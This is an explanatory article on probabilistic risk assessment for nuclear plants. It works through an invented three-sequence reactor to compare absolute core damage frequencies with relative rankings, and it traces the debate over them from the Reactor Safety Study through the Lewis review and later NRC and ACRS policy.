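# Absolute probabilities and relative rankings in probabilistic risk assessment

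## What a probabilistic risk assessment calculates

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which many countries call probabilistic safety assessment, is a method for estimating how likely a complicated engineered system is to have a serious accident, and in what ways. Engineers use it on systems such as nuclear power plants and spacecraft. The analyst lists the chains of failures that could cause such an accident, estimates a probability for each step, multiplies the probabilities within each chain, and adds the results.

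A PRA produces a total and a ranking. The total is a frequency, such as one accident with severe fuel damage per 50,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The ranking shows how much each chain or component contributes to that total. Many engineers have long trusted the ranking more. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), holds that the value of each output depends on the decision at hand. It rejects the bluntest form of the engineers' view, "The quantitative results are meaningless—only the insights matter," and also the opposite habit of reading off the total and ignoring the accidents behind it.

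The analyst computes a ranking from the same estimates as the total. Anyone who trusts the ranking but not the total therefore needs a reason to think that errors in those estimates distort the ranking less than the total.

Engineers have preferred comparisons since the method's early days. In 1962 Bell Labs devised the fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine, for the US ballistic missile programme, and nuclear engineers soon adopted it. According to Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, engineers used the trees only to compare variations of a design, because limited data and the possibility of unforeseen mishaps could cause large errors in the overall probabilities. In 1967 the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer proposed estimating the probabilities and consequences of a full range of accidents, and the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 became the first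 comprehensive PRA of nuclear plants.

### From a first disturbance to a total

Suppose that only three chains of failure matter at an invented reactor, though the PRA of a real plant lists thousands. Each chain starts with an initiating event, which the NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* defines as an event that challenges normal operation and requires a successful response. The first chain starts with a loss of outside power, which has a frequency of 0.05 a year. The time between these losses varies, but it averages 20 years.

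An event tree sets out what can follow a blackout as a series of yes-or-no questions. The first is whether at least one of the two diesel generators starts. If one does, the cooling pumps keep running and the reactor is safe. If both fail, which has a probability of 0.001, the second question is whether the crew restores power before the fuel overheats. One time in five it does not. Of the 0.05 blackouts a year, 0.04995 end with a diesel running, 0.00004 with power restored in time, and 0.00001 with damaged fuel. The path to damaged fuel is an accident sequence, and its frequency is the blackout frequency multiplied by the probability of each failure: 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.00001 a year, or 10⁻⁵. Each probability assumes that the earlier failures have already happened, so the 0.2 is the chance of not restoring power in time given that both diesels have failed. That chance could differ a good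 deal from the chance on an ordinary day.

Engineers calculate the 0.001 for the diesels with a fault tree, which starts with the failure and works backwards to its causes. Suppose that each diesel independently fails to start 2 times in 100. The probability that both fail this way is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. But one shared cause, such as contaminated fuel, can also disable both at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and redundant diesels are a standard example. If its probability is 0.0006, the two branches of the tree add up to 0.001, and the shared cause contributes more than the independent failures.

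The analyst stops breaking failures down at basic events, for which data exist and no further detail is needed. A computer then searches the model for minimal cutsets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the bad outcome. In a plant whose emergency pumps run on electricity, one such combination is a blackout and the failure of every emergency diesel, if nobody restores power. Adding pump failure to this combination would not change the outcome, because the pumps already have no power.

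Analysts break accidents down into smaller events because core damage is too rare to count at any one plant, whereas pumps and valves fail often enough to leave records. Siu and colleagues point out that analysts can pool those records because one pump is roughly interchangeable with another of its type. Whole reactors are not interchangeable because their risks depend heavily on details of design and operation. When a plant has little failure data of its own, analysts usually start from an industry-wide failure rate and update it with the plant's experience using Bayes' theorem. For some operator errors and rare phenomena, they rely on models or expert judgement.

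The other two sequences at the invented reactor work the same way. In the second, a small pipe breaks and cooling water drains away. Emergency pumps replace the water from a tank, but operators must switch the pumps to another supply before the tank runs dry, and they fail to do so 2 times in 1,000. The third starts with a loss of normal cooling, which happens about once a year and harms the fuel only if two backup systems fail in turn.

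| Accident sequence | Calculation | Frequency per year | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of outside power, failure of both diesels, no recovery in time | 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.2 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 67% |
| Small pipe break, failure to switch the pumps over | 0.002 × 0.002 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 27% |
| Loss of normal cooling, failure of first backup, failure of second backup | 1 × 0.0001 × 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 7% |
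| Total | | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% (parts rounded) |

The total is the reactor's core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that severely damage its fuel. An accident can count even if the fuel doesn't melt and nothing escapes from the building. A PRA that stops here is a Level 1 PRA. Level 2 also estimates releases of radioactive material, and Level 3 adds the harm to people and the economy. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the uncertainties are smallest at Level 1 and largest at Level 3, where the calculations include the wind.

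At 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, the average interval between accidents would be about 67,000 years. No reactor will run that long, and Siu and colleagues call such intervals a theoretical concept. The frequency is still useful for calculating probabilities over shorter periods. The invented reactor's chance of damaging its core over 40 years of operation is about 0.0006, or one in 1,700.

Its total is similar to real ones. Siu and colleagues collected estimates for 61 American reactor units, most of them from 2008 or later, and found core damage frequencies from about 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁴ a year, with a median near 5 × 10⁻⁵. This 25-fold range comes partly from real differences between plants and partly from differences in how the analysts built their models, so a ranking of plants is harder to interpret than it looks.

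### Three uses of the result

Anyone who compares the total with a limit or with another hazard is using it as an absolute figure. If a regulator allowed one core damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, the invented reactor would pass by a factor of almost seven. That verdict is sound only if the total is about right, and the total counts any sequence the analyst failed to think of as zero.

The ranking is useful for deciding what to improve. Two thirds of the risk at this reactor comes from problems with the electricity supply, so an owner with money for one improvement should look there first. This would be true even if all three frequencies were ten times higher, because each one's share of the total would be the same.

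The third use is the risk difference, the change in the total when the owner alters the plant. Suppose the owner adds a third diesel of another make, which cuts the chance of losing every diesel from 0.001 to 0.0002. The frequency of the blackout sequence falls to 2 × 10⁻⁶, the total falls to 7 × 10⁻⁶, and the difference is 8 × 10⁻⁶ accidents a year. The difference comes from a comparison, but it is still an absolute figure with units, and whether it justifies the price of a diesel depends on its size.

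Siu and colleagues note that a risk difference is less sensitive to many uncertainties than the two totals used to calculate it, since both totals come from the same model. In the diesel example, the subtraction cancels the pipe-break sequence and any mistake in it, but not a mistake in the blackout frequency. Calculating a risk difference is therefore less demanding than calculating a total but more demanding than ranking, because the affected sequences must be right in absolute terms while the rest matter much less.

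### More than one ranking

The simplest method ranks whole sequences by their share of the total. A maintenance manager wants to know about individual components, such as pumps and diesel generators, so analysts also use importance measures, which are formulas that score how much one component or event affects the total. Two are in common use.

Fussell-Vesely importance is the fraction of the total that would vanish if an event never happened. Write R for the present total and R₀ for the total with the event's probability set to zero:

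Fussell-Vesely importance = (R − R₀) / R

For the failure of both diesels, R₀ is 5 × 10⁻⁶, so the importance is (1.5 × 10⁻⁵ − 5 × 10⁻⁶) / 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.67.

Risk achievement worth runs the other way and shows how much worse things would get if the event were certain. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, defined it as a guide to which features most need maintenance and checks on their reliability. With R₁ for the total when the event's probability is one:

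Risk achievement worth = R₁ / R

If neither diesel could ever start, the blackout sequence would have a frequency of 0.05 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.01 a year and the total would be 0.010005. Dividing that total by 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ gives 667. The measure can also be defined as a risk difference, R₁ − R, in accidents per year.

The two measures can give very different rankings. The first backup cooling system in the third sequence has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.07, a tenth of the diesels' score, but its risk achievement worth is 668, almost the same as theirs. Improving that backup would reduce the risk very little, while losing it would be as bad as losing both diesels. Which component ranks first in a PRA therefore depends on whether the owner wants to know what to improve or what to keep working.

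The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts that advises the NRC, addressed this problem in a letter to the agency's chairman, *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000). The letter called the choice of measure somewhat arbitrary. It gave the example of a scheme that puts a component in the top class if its Fussell-Vesely importance exceeds 0.005 and its risk achievement worth exceeds 2, or if the first exceeds 0.1 or the second exceeds 100. Other schemes used other numbers, and how any of these choices related to core damage frequency was unknown. The committee also warned that a PRA with poor coverage of fires, human performance or periods of shutdown distorts the scores. Where analysts can calculate a decision's effect on core damage frequency, the committee preferred that to importance measures, which is at odds with the view that only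 rankings count.

### How uncertain the numbers are

So far every input has been a single value, such as a diesel failure rate of 2 in 100 starts. In practice the analyst does not know these values exactly, and a careful PRA carries this uncertainty through to the final result. The number of times a diesel will fail in its next hundred starts is a matter of chance, even if its failure rate is known exactly. The failure rate itself is fixed but unknown, and uncertainty about it, which more evidence would reduce, is called state-of-knowledge uncertainty. The analyst treats core damage frequency the same way, assuming it has a true value and assigning probabilities to the possible values.

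Percentiles describe the spread. If the 95th percentile of a core damage frequency is 10⁻⁴ a year, the analyst judges that there is a 95% probability that the true value is below 10⁻⁴. In an example from Siu and colleagues, the distribution is lognormal (a bell curve when plotted on a logarithmic scale), with a 5th percentile of 10⁻⁶ and a 95th percentile of 10⁻⁴. The median, which the true value is equally likely to be above or below, is 10⁻⁵, and the mean is 2.7 × 10⁻⁵.

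The gap between the mean and the median follows from the shape of the curve. The natural logarithm of the frequency follows a bell curve, whose 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above its middle. Here the 95th percentile is ten times the median, so the standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, is ln 10 / 1.645, or about 1.40. The mean of a lognormal distribution is its median times e raised to the power σ²/2, here a factor of 2.7. A few very high candidate values pull the mean up, and the very low ones can't offset them because they can't fall below zero. The mean is at the 76th percentile, so the analyst believes that the true frequency is probably lower than the mean. The most likely value, the mode, is lower still, at 1.4 × 10⁻⁶.

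One analyst with one set of beliefs could therefore report 1.4, 10 or 27 accidents per million reactor-years, a spread of almost twentyfold, without changing any estimate. A total is hard to interpret unless it is labeled as a mean or a median. Under its guidance on changes to a plant, the NRC compares means with its numerical guidelines. Siu and colleagues defend this on practical grounds, because the mean is a single number, is easy to compute and, unlike the median, reflects the long upper tail. They concede that it has no everyday intuitive meaning. The NRC tells the public that PRA results "can't be reduced to a single number".

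Published ranges also tend to be too narrow. In a set of full-scope studies from the 1980s, Siu and colleagues found that the 95th percentile was in most cases about ten times the 5th or more. These ranges typically covered uncertainty about inputs such as failure rates. They left out uncertainty about whether the model was right, which analysts usually explore by changing an assumption and rerunning the calculation. They also left out uncertainty about completeness, meaning whether the model contains all the sequences that matter.

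A ranking of sequences may be less reliable than the total frequency. The frequency of a single sequence can be uncertain by several powers of ten, while the total has a much smaller spread because overestimates in some sequences partly offset underestimates in others. Errors do not offset each other this way when the same mistake affects every sequence. The ranking depends on the individual frequencies, so two sequences with wide, overlapping ranges can easily be ranked in the wrong order even when their sum is about right.

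## What official reviews and practitioners concluded

The specialists who reviewed nuclear PRAs for the US government mostly trusted the ranking more than the total, even though wide, overlapping ranges are a reason to distrust a ranking. Their preference became official policy in 1979, after a dispute over a single study, and practitioners have repeated and qualified it ever since.

### The claims of 1975

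Wellock reports that in the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, based its official estimate of the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident on a poll of experts. The estimate was around one in a million per reactor-year, though the commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact value.

The Reactor Safety Study, which engineers often call WASH-1400 after its report number, replaced the poll with a calculation. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), directed about 60 people on it for three years. The executive summary of the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 a year for the 100 reactors that the agency expected to be running by about 1980. It put the chance of an accident at any of them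 killing 1,000 people or more at one in a million a year, the same as for a meteor striking a US population centre and killing as many. It estimated that a person living near a reactor had one chance in five billion a year of dying in an accident there, against one in 4,000 for a car crash. It also estimated that other accidents and natural disasters were about 10,000 times more likely than reactors to kill large numbers of people.

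All of these are absolute figures, and the team published them so that readers could compare nuclear power with other hazards. It estimated the uncertainty in the probabilities at a factor of five in either direction. It admitted that it could not prove it had considered every accident, but thought it unlikely that it had missed one big enough to change the overall risk significantly. In the main report, the team also noted that earlier uses of the same reliability techniques had generally produced failure estimates so small that they contradicted common experience.

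### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the calculations, and Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC with misgivings, especially about the executive summary. In July 1977 the agency set up a seven-member review group led by Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The group included past critics and defenders of the study, as well as people new to the argument.

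After a year of work, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the absolute probabilities in Rasmussen's study were too high or too low. They were certain that the error bands were too narrow, but could not say by how much. Rasmussen's team had often adopted the pessimistic values that regulators prefer, which pushed the estimates up, as did giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident, as the crew of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama did during a fire in 1975. The study also missed some accident sequences and treated common-cause failures poorly, which made the estimates too low.

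One calculation shows how much a single judgement could change an estimate. Control rods shut a reactor down, and the team wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If rods fail independently, the probability that all three fail is (10⁻⁴)³, or 10⁻¹². If one rod failure in a hundred causes the other two to fail as well, it is 0.01 × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁶. The team treated these results as lower and upper bounds and took the square root of their product, which is 10⁻⁹. An ordinary average would have given about 5 × 10⁻⁷, five hundred times as much. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". With so little data, they would have preferred bounds to a single number.

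Other flaws affected the results less. The team had fitted nearly all its data to lognormal distributions, sometimes badly, but the group thought this unlikely to shift a result by more than a factor of two or three. NRC staff checked the study's estimate for failure of the whole shutdown system against experience. They counted one such failure, which operators had discovered during a test, in 659 reactor-years. If monthly tests leave a fault hidden for two weeks on average, that record implies about 6 failures in 100,000 demands, four to five times the study's estimate.

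The group complained that the NRC had made too little use of the ranking, and wanted it to use such information much more. Rasmussen's team had found that small pipe breaks, human errors and transients (disturbances that require a reactor to shut down) contributed heavily to the risk. Siu and colleagues recount that this surprised specialists, who had concentrated on the rupture of a large pipe. Three years later, the agency's research and regulatory priorities still did not adequately reflect these findings. The group could point to one success, involving a check valve problem that was the largest contributor to core melt at the pressurized-water reactor in the study. The plants with that problem had already dealt with it.

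The group did not accept the whole ranking, however, because it was not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human action added as little to the risk as the study claimed. Siu and colleagues list fires, floods, earthquakes and high winds among the hazards that later PRAs found significant, which supports the group's doubt. The omissions that made the study's total doubtful had therefore also damaged its ranking, which was misleading about fires although it was helpful about pipe breaks.

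The published ranking also would not have fitted many other reactors. The team had studied two reactors in detail and applied the results to another 98. One of the two had an automatic pump trip that cut the calculated probability of one kind of core melt by a factor of ten. Many other reactors lacked it, so that accident would have had a larger share of the total at those reactors.

Lewis and colleagues gave detailed reasons for distrusting the probabilities. Their findings contain no matching argument for trusting the ranking.

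The group as a whole called the method sound, but one member, Frank von Hippel of Princeton University, questioned in a footnote whether anyone could apply it well enough to give high confidence that the probability of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. If the true frequency were one in 100 reactor-years, there would still be about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of seeing no melts in that time, so experience could rule out only frequencies above roughly that level. The study's estimate of one in 20,000 reactor-years was 200 times lower, and only its model supported the difference.

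### How the finding became an instruction

The NRC's commissioners accepted the review on 18 January 1979, in a statement that Hendrie (1979), the agency's chairman, sent to three congressional subcommittees. They withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said they did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk of a reactor accident as reliable. They also supported wider use of PRA in regulation.

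The same day, the commission's secretary issued the detailed rules in *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report* (Chilk, 1979), which set out what the staff could do until the agency had fuller guidance.

| Use | Condition |
|---|---|
| Estimating the relative importance of accident sequences or other plant features | They must be similar enough that a lack of adequate data does not invalidate the comparison |
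| Estimating the absolute failure probability of a subsystem | Adequate data must exist, and the analyst must be able to quantify the uncertainties or support a conservative analysis |
| Using the study's event probabilities in a regulatory decision | Never as the principal basis; staff may compare alternative designs or requirements if they explicitly consider the Lewis group's criticisms |
| Comparing the study's overall nuclear risk with other risks | Staff must indicate the wide uncertainty and should note how hard it is to place high confidence in estimates well below the values set by experience |

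The wording of the last condition closely follows von Hippel's footnote, so one member's reservation became guidance for the whole staff.

The 1979 policy favoured comparisons, but with conditions, including a test of whether the items compared were similar. Two sequences that depend on the same type of pump would pass that test more easily than a pipe break and an earthquake, whose frequencies come from unrelated data. The policy also accepted absolute figures for subsystems with good failure data. It was therefore more qualified than the popular view that rankings are sound and absolute figures are not.

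The decision immediately discouraged PRA of any kind. The NRC historian's blog post *The Reactor Safety Study* quotes Tom Murley, later a senior official at the agency, who recalled that it "had a chilling effect on the staff". The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months after the decision. It involved a small loss of coolant and operator error, both of which the study had ranked high, and the accident's investigators called for more PRA.

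### The dispute of 1991

By 1991 the NRC's staff were using PRA widely. In a letter to the agency's chairman on 19 July, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) said that many of them were using it badly (reprinted in Weeks, 1993, *First Report of the NRC PRA External Review Group*). The committee wrote that bottom-line probabilities, whether of core melt or of deaths, "are among the weakest results of a PRA", and that this had been widely recognized since the Reactor Safety Study. Yet staff members quoted core damage probabilities to three significant figures. The committee thought that even the first figure was rarely accurate enough to play an important role in a regulatory decision. By that standard, an analyst who reports 5 × 10⁻⁵ should rely only on the power of ten.

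The committee wanted the agency to keep using the totals, but with caution and sophistication, and it recommended a more mathematical approach. The agency should choose how confident it wanted to be in a decision, then use the total and its uncertainty together to check whether the case reached that level. If the limit is 10⁻⁴ accidents a year and the agency wants 95% confidence, a plant with a median of 10⁻⁵ and a 95th percentile of 10⁻⁴ just passes, while a plant with the same median and a wider spread fails. The committee also wanted the agency to weigh the consequences of a wrong decision.

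The committee also warned that if analysts build cautious assumptions into a PRA and regulators then add their own margin of safety, the agency can deceive itself or waste resources. Cautious assumptions can also distort rankings, because analysts rarely apply them evenly and so inflate the estimates for some sequences more than others.

The committee cited general recognition for its central claim and gave no evidence. It also wrote that the bottom-line probabilities have the greatest uncertainties, which appears to conflict with the finding of Siu and colleagues that single sequences are usually more uncertain than the total. The committee did not explain which uncertainties it meant, but both statements can be true if it was thinking of errors that do not offset one another, such as missing sequences, or of death tolls, which require further uncertain calculations after core damage.

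The executive director for operations, who led the staff, replied on 1 October and disagreed with most of the letter. The ACRS's *The Consistent Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (1991), the committee's answer that December, quotes the reply. The director saw no major problems in the staff's use of PRA, described the staff as "well aware of the uncertainty and unreliability of PRA", and considered formal decision rules impractical for the time being. The committee answered that it had never used the word "unreliability", which means something different from uncertainty. An estimate with a wide range is uncertain, but it can still be reliable if the truth falls inside such ranges as often as the analyst claims. The director also argued that only conservative estimates are possible where data are missing. The committee replied that such estimates are suitable for calculating a bound but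 never for finding the actual risk.

The staff nevertheless formed a working group to review their own practice. In its report (NRC 1994), the group wrote that PRA could estimate both the relative and the absolute safety significance of an issue, so the staff had not limited PRA to rankings. The ACRS had asked for more statisticians, but B. John Garrick, an engineering consultant and outside reviewer whose comments appear in the report by Weeks, found too much statistics in the group's draft guidance and too little about how plants work and get into trouble. Garrick used "bottom line" to mean a set of accident scenarios that analysts can rank and break down to find a plant's weak points.

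The next year, the commissioners set out a general policy in the NRC's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995). They committed to using PRA more, as far as methods and data allowed, to complement the agency's traditional rules. Those rules rest on defence in depth, which means providing several layers of protection in case one fails. The commissioners answered the objection that PRA is uncertain by saying that the gaps in knowledge exist under any approach and that PRA often exposes them. They conceded that the PRAs plant owners had recently submitted were not a complete basis for regulatory decisions.

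In 1979 the agency had distinguished relative results from absolute ones. Its 1995 policy instead distinguished mainly between using PRA as one input to a decision and using it as the sole basis. This left room for the numerical limits that the agency adopted later.

### The case for keeping the numbers

Siu and colleagues give a practical reason for rejecting the view that only the insights matter. A regulator has to compare accidents started by a broken pump with accidents started by an earthquake, and frequencies provide a common scale for such different hazards. These comparisons also show a weakness in rankings. The two estimates come from different data, so their errors may not cancel, and each must be roughly right in absolute terms before their order means much. Suppose the invented three-sequence reactor also had an earthquake sequence with an estimated frequency of 4 × 10⁻⁶ a year,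 uncertain by a factor of ten either way. That sequence could rank first or last among the four.

George Apostolakis, an MIT professor who later became an NRC commissioner, defended the method but gave less weight to its total risk estimates. In *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2003), he wrote that engineers do these analyses to learn what could go wrong and which failures deserve attention first, "not to produce a set of numbers". Experienced analysts look first at the uncertainties and the dominant scenarios, and become more suspicious as the reported probabilities get smaller.

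His examples show how a ranking can identify the scenarios that contribute most to risk. A traditional review of the space shuttle's auxiliary power units had identified 313 failure scenarios and placed 106 on a list of critical items. A quantitative analysis attributed 99% of the probability of losing the crew or vehicle to 20 scenarios, two of which were missing from the list. At the Tooele incinerator for chemical weapons, analysts working before construction ended found that the build-up and ignition of vapour in an airlock dominated the risk to workers. Engineers added a vent and limited how long anything could stay in the airlock.

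Because the shuttle figure is a share of a total, it would stay the same if every probability were off by the same factor, but it would be wrong if the analysts had badly underestimated a few of the scenarios they set aside.

Apostolakis also gives an example in which an absolute figure, though very uncertain, corrected a less accurate belief. Before the Reactor Safety Study, specialists had assumed that severe core damage was extremely unlikely and that its consequences would be catastrophic. The study estimated a much higher frequency than they had expected, on the order of one event in 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years, and showed that the consequences would not always be catastrophic.

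According to Apostolakis, an industry asks more of PRA results as it gains experience with the method. Engineers are sceptical at first, then start to act on failure modes the analysis has revealed, and eventually trust it enough to relax old requirements that add too little safety to justify their cost. Finding a new failure mode doesn't require an accurate total, but to drop a requirement the owner has to know how much safety would be lost, which is a risk difference. Apostolakis dates the start of the last phase in US nuclear regulation to 1998, and insists that even in this phase PRA results are never the only ground for a decision.

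NASA's requirements for crewed spacecraft call for a limit on the absolute risk to the crew. But in *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems* (2019), Robert Youngblood of Idaho National Laboratory and Homayoon Dezfuli of NASA warn against simply checking a PRA's total against such a limit. They want the decision-maker to rely on a safety case, an organized body of evidence that includes a frank account of its limitations. They think PRA makes it possible to rank contributors to risk defensibly, and then to reduce each one or explain why it is acceptable.

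They give two reasons for caution about totals. The first is that a target can influence the modelling, because analysts with limited budgets tend to stop when the answer looks good enough. When the NRC required every US nuclear plant to search for vulnerabilities, it set no official target for core damage frequency, but most plants reported values well below the target they assumed. This doesn't prove bias, since the plants may have been that safe.

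The second reason is that a PRA cannot include failure modes that nobody has thought of. Youngblood and Dezfuli note that the first few flights of new launch vehicles have been relatively risky for this reason, and they treat a PRA's result as a rough upper limit on how reliable the mature system will be. They suggest that engineers instead start from the risk threshold, work out how reliable each subsystem must be to meet it, and then ask whether they can achieve and confirm that reliability.

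The second reason also applies to rankings. Youngblood and Dezfuli concede that nobody can be sure a model of a novel system contains all the important contributors. An unknown failure mode is missing from both the ranking and the total, so a manager who works down the list will fix real problems but may miss the largest one.

### How much the agreement proves

The experts who preferred rankings were not independent of one another. Lewis, who chaired the 1978 review, was a member of the ACRS in 1991 and added a note thoroughly endorsing its July letter. Herbert Kouts, another member of the 1978 group, was an outside reviewer of the staff's guidance in 1993. Apostolakis said that debates on the ACRS had shaped his views, and he thanked Dezfuli for comments on his article, which Youngblood and Dezfuli later cited in defence of PRA. As a commissioner, Apostolakis also began the project that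 led to the guide by Siu and colleagues. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected experts would be. The 1978 review deserves the most weight, because the NRC deliberately put both critics and defenders of the study in the group.

The use of totals to promote nuclear power may also have hurt their reputation. According to the NRC's historian, some officials at the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to use fault trees to prove to the public that reactors were safe. The study's totals served that purpose and critics attacked them, while nobody was using the ranking this way.

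In their review, Lewis and colleagues judged expert opinion by how much experience the experts had. They observed that racetrack betting odds match the results remarkably well over the long run because handicappers have so much experience of races. They worried about really large errors only where experts had no experience at all. Engineers do have some experience with rankings, since they can inspect a valve or an airlock identified by a PRA and see whether the danger is real. But an inspection can confirm only that a failure path exists, not that it should rank first rather than fifth.

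Severe accidents are too rare to give experts the kind of feedback that handicappers get. Siu and colleagues point out that an accident that followed the most likely sequence in a PRA would not prove the PRA right, and one that followed an unlikely sequence would not necessarily prove it wrong. The experts' shared preference for rankings is therefore good evidence that rankings have been useful in practice, but weak evidence that they are more accurate than totals. Testing whether they are more accurate requires working out how errors pass through the calculation, or having different analysts assess the same plant and comparing their answers.

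## When rankings survive errors and when they do not

Whether a mistake distorts the total or the ranking depends on where it enters the calculation. The invented reactor is a simple example, with only three sequences: a blackout at 10⁻⁵ a year, a pipe break at 4 × 10⁻⁶ and a loss of normal cooling at 10⁻⁶. They add up to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ a year.

### Three mistakes at one reactor

Suppose the analyst's records missed four out of every five disturbances of every type. Each sequence starts with one disturbance, so each true frequency is five times the estimate and the true total is 7.5 × 10⁻⁵. Each sequence's share of the total does not change, so the owner would still be right to work on the electricity supply first. But the reactor's margin below the limit of 10⁻⁴ is a factor of only 1.3, compared with the estimated factor of almost seven.

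Now suppose the records are right, but operators fail to switch the pumps over 10 times in 1,000 instead of 2. The pipe break rises to 2 × 10⁻⁵ and overtakes the blackout, while the total roughly doubles, to 3.1 × 10⁻⁵. The ranking fails worse than the total here, because a regulator who compared the total with the limit would still reach the right verdict, but an owner who followed the ranking would buy a diesel generator when the money should have gone to training operators.

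Finally, suppose the analyst never thought of a flood that damages the fuel with a frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁵ a year. The true total is then three times the estimate, and the list omits the largest contributor.

| Mistake in the PRA | True total per year | True largest contributor | True benefit of an extra diesel, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | Blackout, 67% | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| All disturbances five times too rare | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ | Blackout, 67% | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
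| Operator error five times too rare | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | Pipe break, 65% | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Flood left out | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | Flood, 67% | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |

The last column is a difference between two risks, so the operator error and the flood cancel out. This assumes that the diesels do not affect the flood risk. If the flood also cut the outside power, the extra diesel would reduce risk by more. An error in the blackout frequency does not cancel, so the calculated benefit is five times too low when the analyst undercounts blackouts.

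An uncertain risk difference can still settle a decision. Fleming (2003), in *Issues and Recommendations for Advancement of PRA Technology in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, a consultant's report to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, described a proposal to inspect repaired pipe welds less often. Analysts did not know exactly how often such welds fail or how much inspection helps, so the resulting change in core damage frequency was uncertain by several powers of ten. But the analysis gave more than 99.9% confidence that the change was below the NRC's guideline.

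### What an omission does to the arithmetic

If the PRA calculates a total frequency R and everything it leaves out has frequency U, the true total is R + U, and a sequence with frequency f has a true share of f / (R + U) instead of f / R. An omission can therefore only make the total too low. It also inflates every listed share by the same factor, which is three in the flood example, so the listed sequences stay in the right order.

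U cannot be calculated within the model. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats completeness as its own type of uncertainty. Part of its approach to this uncertainty is to keep monitoring the plant after a decision and correct what goes wrong.

A missing sequence can distort component rankings more easily than sequence rankings, because it can involve components that are already in the model. Suppose the flood damages the fuel only if the first backup cooling system also fails. That system's Fussell-Vesely importance is then 0.69, not the 0.07 in the PRA, and the score for losing both diesels drops from 0.67 to 0.22. In a realistic example from Fleming, a fire may disable one of two redundant sets of safety equipment while the second set fails by chance, so a PRA without fires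 can badly understate how much the second set matters.

### Shared errors that grow at different rates

Undercounting the disturbances did not change the sequences' shares of the total, because every sequence contains exactly one disturbance. A uniform error in the failure probabilities can change both the shares and the ranking, because some sequences need more failures than others. If every failure probability at the invented reactor is five times too low and the disturbance frequencies are right, the frequency of the pipe break sequence, which needs one failure, rises fivefold to 2 × 10⁻⁵. The cooling loss sequence needs two failures, so its frequency rises twenty-five-fold to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ and overtakes that of the pipe break. The blackout sequence rises to 6.5 × 10⁻⁴, and the total is 46 times the original estimate.

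If every failure probability is wrong by a factor of c, the probability of a sequence that needs k failures is wrong by a factor of cᵏ. Rauzy (2018), in *Notes on Computational Uncertainties in Probabilistic Risk/Safety Assessment*, tested this effect on large models of one American and two European nuclear plants. Doubling the probability of every basic event multiplied the calculated accident probability by 10, 26 and 17, as one would expect if a typical minimal cutset contained three to five events. Rauzy considered an error of this size realistic and warned that it could leave the total with little meaning. It would also affect the ranking, since accidents that need many failures would move up relative to those that need few.

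### The chance that two sequences are in the wrong order

How far apart must two estimates be before their order means anything? Suppose both are lognormal, with medians m₁ and m₂, where m₁ is the larger. Their logarithms follow bell curves with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. The logarithm of their ratio also follows a bell curve (assuming the two logarithms are jointly normal), with mean ln(m₁/m₂) and variance

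σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂

Here ρ is the correlation between the two errors. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together. The order is wrong when the true ratio is below one, which has probability

Φ( −ln(m₁/m₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) )

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x.

The blackout and the pipe break have medians of 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁶, so the logarithm of the ratio of their medians is ln 2.5, or 0.92. If each has a 95th percentile ten times its median, the standard deviation of each logarithm is 1.40. If the errors are independent, the log ratio has a standard deviation of 1.98, and the order has a 32% chance of being wrong. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation falls to 0.63 and the chance of a wrong order falls to 7%.

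By the same formula, for the analyst to be 95% sure of the order, one median must be 26 times the other if the errors are independent, but only 2.8 times if their correlation is 0.9. When all three sequences at the invented reactor have independent errors of this size, there is only about a 64% probability that the blackout is truly the largest.

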